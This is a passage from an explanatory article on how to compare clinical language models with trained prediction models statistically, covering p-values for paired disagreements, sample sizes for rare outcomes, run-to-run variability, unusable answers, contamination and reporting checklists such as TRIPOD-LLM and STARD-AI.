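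Suppose b positive patients are caught only by model X and c only by model Y. If the models are equally sensitive, each disagreement is as likely to favor X as Y, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

p = 2 × (probability of at most min(b, c) heads in b + c fair tosses)

By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

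The published rates do not show how many patients the two pain systems disagreed on, but they do set a lower bound on the p-value. At 72 hours, the hybrid caught three more episodes than the trained model. In the case most favorable to the hybrid, it caught all 20 episodes the trained model caught, plus three more. Then b = 3 and c = 0, so p = 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. At 48 hours, the most favorable case is b = 5 and c = 0, which gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.06. If the hybrid instead missed one episode that the trained model caught, p would be 0.38 at 72 hours (b = 4, c = 1) and 0.13 at 48 hours (b = 6, c = 1).

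Neither gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, even under the assumption most favorable to the hybrid. The fact that sensitivity rose at both times is some evidence for the hybrid. But the two results are not independent, because many patients in pain at 72 hours were probably also in pain at 48 hours. The evidence for a gain in accuracy is weaker still, because the hybrid also raised a few more false alarms. The most favorable splits are 5 to 3 at 48 hours and 3 to 1 at 72 hours, with p-values of 0.73 and 0.63.

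Zhuang and colleagues tested significance by shuffling the outcome labels 1,000 times. The hybrid's AUROC was far higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. This shows that the hybrid predicts pain better than chance, but not that it predicts pain better than the trained model.

The same method can also confirm a difference. In the Düsseldorf appendicitis data, the hybrid missed 15 of 230 cases and GPT-5.5 missed 78. Even if they missed none of the same children, which is the pairing least favorable to the hybrid, the split is 78 to 15 and the p-value is far below 0.001. In the heart-disease study, by contrast, the hybrid classified only two more patients correctly than the five trained models voting together. Even the split most favorable to the hybrid, 2 to 0, gives a p-value of 0.5.

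A study that compares many systems will also find some differences by chance. Twenty comparisons between equally good models will produce, on average, one p-value below 0.05. *TRIAGE* therefore recommends adjusting for the number of comparisons.

### How many patients a rare outcome requires

The standard error formula also gives the number of patients a study needs. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within 5 percentage points, researchers need 1.96² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.05² = 246 positive patients. If 2.9% of patients die, as in MIMIC-IV, that takes about 8,500 admissions. With the 29 deaths expected among 1,000 admissions, the margin would be about 15 points either way.

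Researchers can save effort by taking 246 deaths and a random sample of 246 survivors, but a measured specificity of 90% would then have a margin of error of almost 4 percentage points. At a prevalence of 2.9% and a sensitivity of 80%, the positive predictive value could be anywhere from 15% to 28%. Including more survivors is better if the cost of running the models allows it.

Estimating AUROC precisely also requires enough positive patients. *powerROC* (2025), a paper about a web tool for sample size calculations, recommends a 95% confidence interval no wider than 0.1. For an expected AUROC of 0.80 and a prevalence of 2.9%, this width requires about 110 deaths, or about 3,800 admissions, by a standard approximation.

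Some published minimums are much lower. *From Test Performance to Risk-Based Effect Sizes* (Zhong, Hartman and Zhang, 2026) suggests at least 10 expected events, which requires 10/π patients at prevalence π, or 345 at a prevalence of 2.9%. All three authors work for a company that develops medical tests. This minimum keeps the statistical formulas from breaking down but does not make the estimates precise. If a model catches 8 of 10 cases, the 95% Wilson interval for its sensitivity runs from 49% to 94%.

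Comparing two models usually takes more patients than measuring one. McNemar's test requires at least six disagreements, all in favor of the same model, for a p-value below 0.05. If the pain hybrid really catches 3 more of every 28 episodes and never misses one that the other model catches, a study with 56 pain episodes would find six additional catches on average, but 44% of such studies would find fewer. An 80% chance of a significant result requires 73 episodes. At the 72-hour prevalence of 10.5%, that is about 690 patients, compared with the 266 in the study.

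Detecting smaller differences requires much larger studies. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) simulates comparisons between a model with 82% sensitivity and 85% specificity and one with 84% for both. Comparisons this close need thousands of records.

### Answers that change between runs

A language model usually picks each word at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at 0 the model almost always picks the most probable word. Zhuang and colleagues used 0.4, so a second run could give different estimates for some patients.

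A small difference in the language model's estimate can change the hybrid's prediction. The hybrid correctly flagged the patient with abdominal cramps, with an average of 0.535. If the language model had estimated 0.60 instead of 0.70, the average would have been 0.485 and the hybrid would have missed the episode. With 28 positive patients, one changed prediction shifts sensitivity by 3.6 points, a third of the gain reported at 72 hours.

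Researchers can run each prompt several times and combine the answers, but the way they combine them changes the operating point. In an invented example, a model outputs yes on 70% of runs for each positive patient and on 20% of runs for each negative one.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 70% | 80% |
| Majority of five runs | 84% | 94% |
| Yes if any of five runs says yes | 99.8% | 33% |

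The example exaggerates the benefit of a majority vote because every answer in it is equally uncertain. A real model gives the same answer every time for many patients, and voting cannot correct an error that the model makes every time. Five runs on 28 pain episodes show how stable the answers are, but they add no patients, so the interval for sensitivity still depends on 28 episodes.

*Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 246 radiology studies published between the end of November 2022 and the end of 2024. Only 56 stated how many times the researchers ran each query. Of the 51 that repeated queries, 42 explained how they combined the answers and 28 measured how well the answers agreed. Only 41 reported temperature or similar settings, or 34 by another count in the same paper.

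### Refusals and malformed answers

A trained model gives every patient a score, but a language model may refuse to answer, reach its output limit before giving a conclusion, or reply in a form that a program cannot read. The pain study's prompt called for a probability tier of high, medium or low. If a reply gives only "medium", someone has to assign it a number before it can be averaged with a trained model's score.

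Researchers have to decide how to handle patients for whom a model gives no usable answer, and this decision can change the results more than the choice of model does. In an invented example, a model is tested on 1,000 patients, 100 of them positive. It gives no usable answer for 20 positive and 30 negative patients. It flags 72 of the other 80 positives and 261 of the other 870 negatives.

| Treatment of the 50 unusable answers | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
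|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the patients | 90.0% | 70.0% | 71.7% |
| Count as no | 72.0% | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| Count as yes | 92.0% | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Count as wrong | 72.0% | 67.7% | 68.1% |

Accuracy changes by less than 4 points, but sensitivity ranges from 72% to 92%. Dropping patients with unusable answers also lowers the prevalence from 10% to 8.4%, and the language model and the trained model are no longer tested on the same people. If the sickest patients have the longest records, and long records cause more failures, positives will be overrepresented among the dropped patients.

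The best way to count an unusable answer depends on what a hospital would do without an answer. If staff would carry on as usual, an unusable answer has the same effect as a no. If a doctor would review the patient, the effect is closer to a yes, though the review takes the doctor's time. Readers can apply any of these rules if a study reports the number of unusable answers separately for patients with and without the outcome.

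### Model versions and training data

Companies withdraw language models or update them, sometimes without changing the product name. Other researchers may then be unable to repeat a study, as happened with the ChatGPT Health test. In the radiology review, all 246 studies named the model, but only 68 gave the exact version and only 88 gave the date of use. If researchers store the model's answers, others can still check the counts after the model is gone.

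Test records may also have been in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. A model that has seen a record with its outcome could repeat the outcome instead of predicting it. This would raise both sensitivity and specificity, so the four counts could not distinguish it from skill. Suh and colleagues found that 99 of the 246 studies used publicly available test data, which are the most likely to have been in a model's training text. Using public data does not prove contamination. The appendicitis tables from Regensburg and Düsseldorf are public, but the language models' modest results on them give no sign that the models had memorized the children's diagnoses.

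Testing on private hospital records reduces this risk, as does testing only on data published after the models' training ended, as Bigan and Dufour did. But test patients can also influence a system through the prompt. Zhuang and colleagues tried three prompts on 20 randomly chosen patients, and clinicians judged the prompts partly by whether the predictions matched the recorded pain scores. The researchers then tested the language model on the full dataset, which probably included those 20 patients. The effect is likely to be small, but choosing the prompt on a separate group of patients would have avoided it.

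### What the reporting guidelines cover

Three checklists apply to these comparisons. TRIPOD+AI, from 2024, covers models that predict a diagnosis or a future outcome and has 27 main items. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to language models and has 19 main items. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. More than 240 people from different fields helped develop it.

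| Information | TRIPOD+AI | TRIPOD-LLM | STARD-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers of positive and negative patients | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the table of results |
| Table of predictions against outcomes | No | No | Yes |
| How the researchers chose the threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes, and whether they set it in advance |
| Confidence intervals | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reason for the sample size | Yes | No | Yes |
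| Treatment of unusable answers | No specific item | No specific item | Yes, as indeterminate results |
| Language model's version and date of use | No specific item | Yes | No specific item |
| Always-negative or always-positive rule | No | No | No |

TRIPOD-LLM, by Gallifant and colleagues, has the most detail on language models. The items to report include the prompts, the temperature, the last date of training, and the dates of the oldest and newest text in the training and test data. For models that developers do not release, the items also include the date the researchers ran the model. TRIPOD-LLM mentions statistical uncertainty only as a topic for the discussion of limitations, so a study that compares a language model with a trained model should follow TRIPOD+AI as well.

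STARD-AI is the only one of the three that requires the four counts. According to *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, researchers should also state whether the share of positive patients matches the population where they intend to use the system, and whether they have stored its outputs for later checks. The 2015 checklist on the EQUATOR Network's website already required the table of results and the precision of the estimates.

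The checklists cover what researchers report, not whether their methods are sound. A study can openly report that it chose its threshold on the test patients, and its results will still overstate the model's performance. Researchers can also leave items blank. One study of sound recordings left the sample size line empty in its STARD-AI checklist.

### What published studies report

Reviews suggest that many published comparisons cannot be checked. *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics* covers 40 studies. Accuracy was the most common measure, reported in 20 studies, followed by F1 in 12, sensitivity in 9 and specificity in 8. According to the review's lists, 15 of the 20 studies that reported accuracy gave neither sensitivity nor specificity. Some of the 40 studies did not make yes/no predictions, so sensitivity and specificity would not always have applied.

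Other reviews found similar gaps. *Large language models in healthcare* reports that accuracy-type scores were the most common and that only a minority of studies examined calibration. *A Systematic Review of Deep Learning and Machine Learning Applications*, which covers studies that combine several kinds of patient data over time, found that most prediction studies used AUROC, F1 and accuracy without assessing calibration or uncertainty, so the problem also affects trained models. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies and found that many left out details of the model and the prompts, and that few shared their code.

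The guidelines had not improved reporting by the end of 2024. Suh and colleagues compared radiology studies from before and after July 25, 2024, when TRIPOD-LLM first appeared online. The share that published full prompts fell from 52% to 30%, and the share that gave the exact model version barely changed, from 27% to 29%. This was an early test, because many of the later studies must have been finished before their authors could read the checklist.

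### What a reader needs to recompute a comparison

A reader can recalculate most of the results in a comparison from a few facts about each system:

- **The four counts:** true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives, with unusable answers listed separately for positive and negative patients.
- **Prevalence:** the share of positive patients in the test set, how the researchers selected the patients, and the share expected where a hospital would use the system.
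- **The threshold:** its value, how the researchers chose it and on which patients. For a system that answers only yes or no, the exact prompt and model version take its place.
- **Constant rules:** the accuracy of predicting no for everyone and yes for everyone, and the same for F1 if the study reports it.
- **Intervals:** a confidence interval for each rate and, for two systems tested on the same patients, the number of positive and negative patients that only one of them classified correctly.
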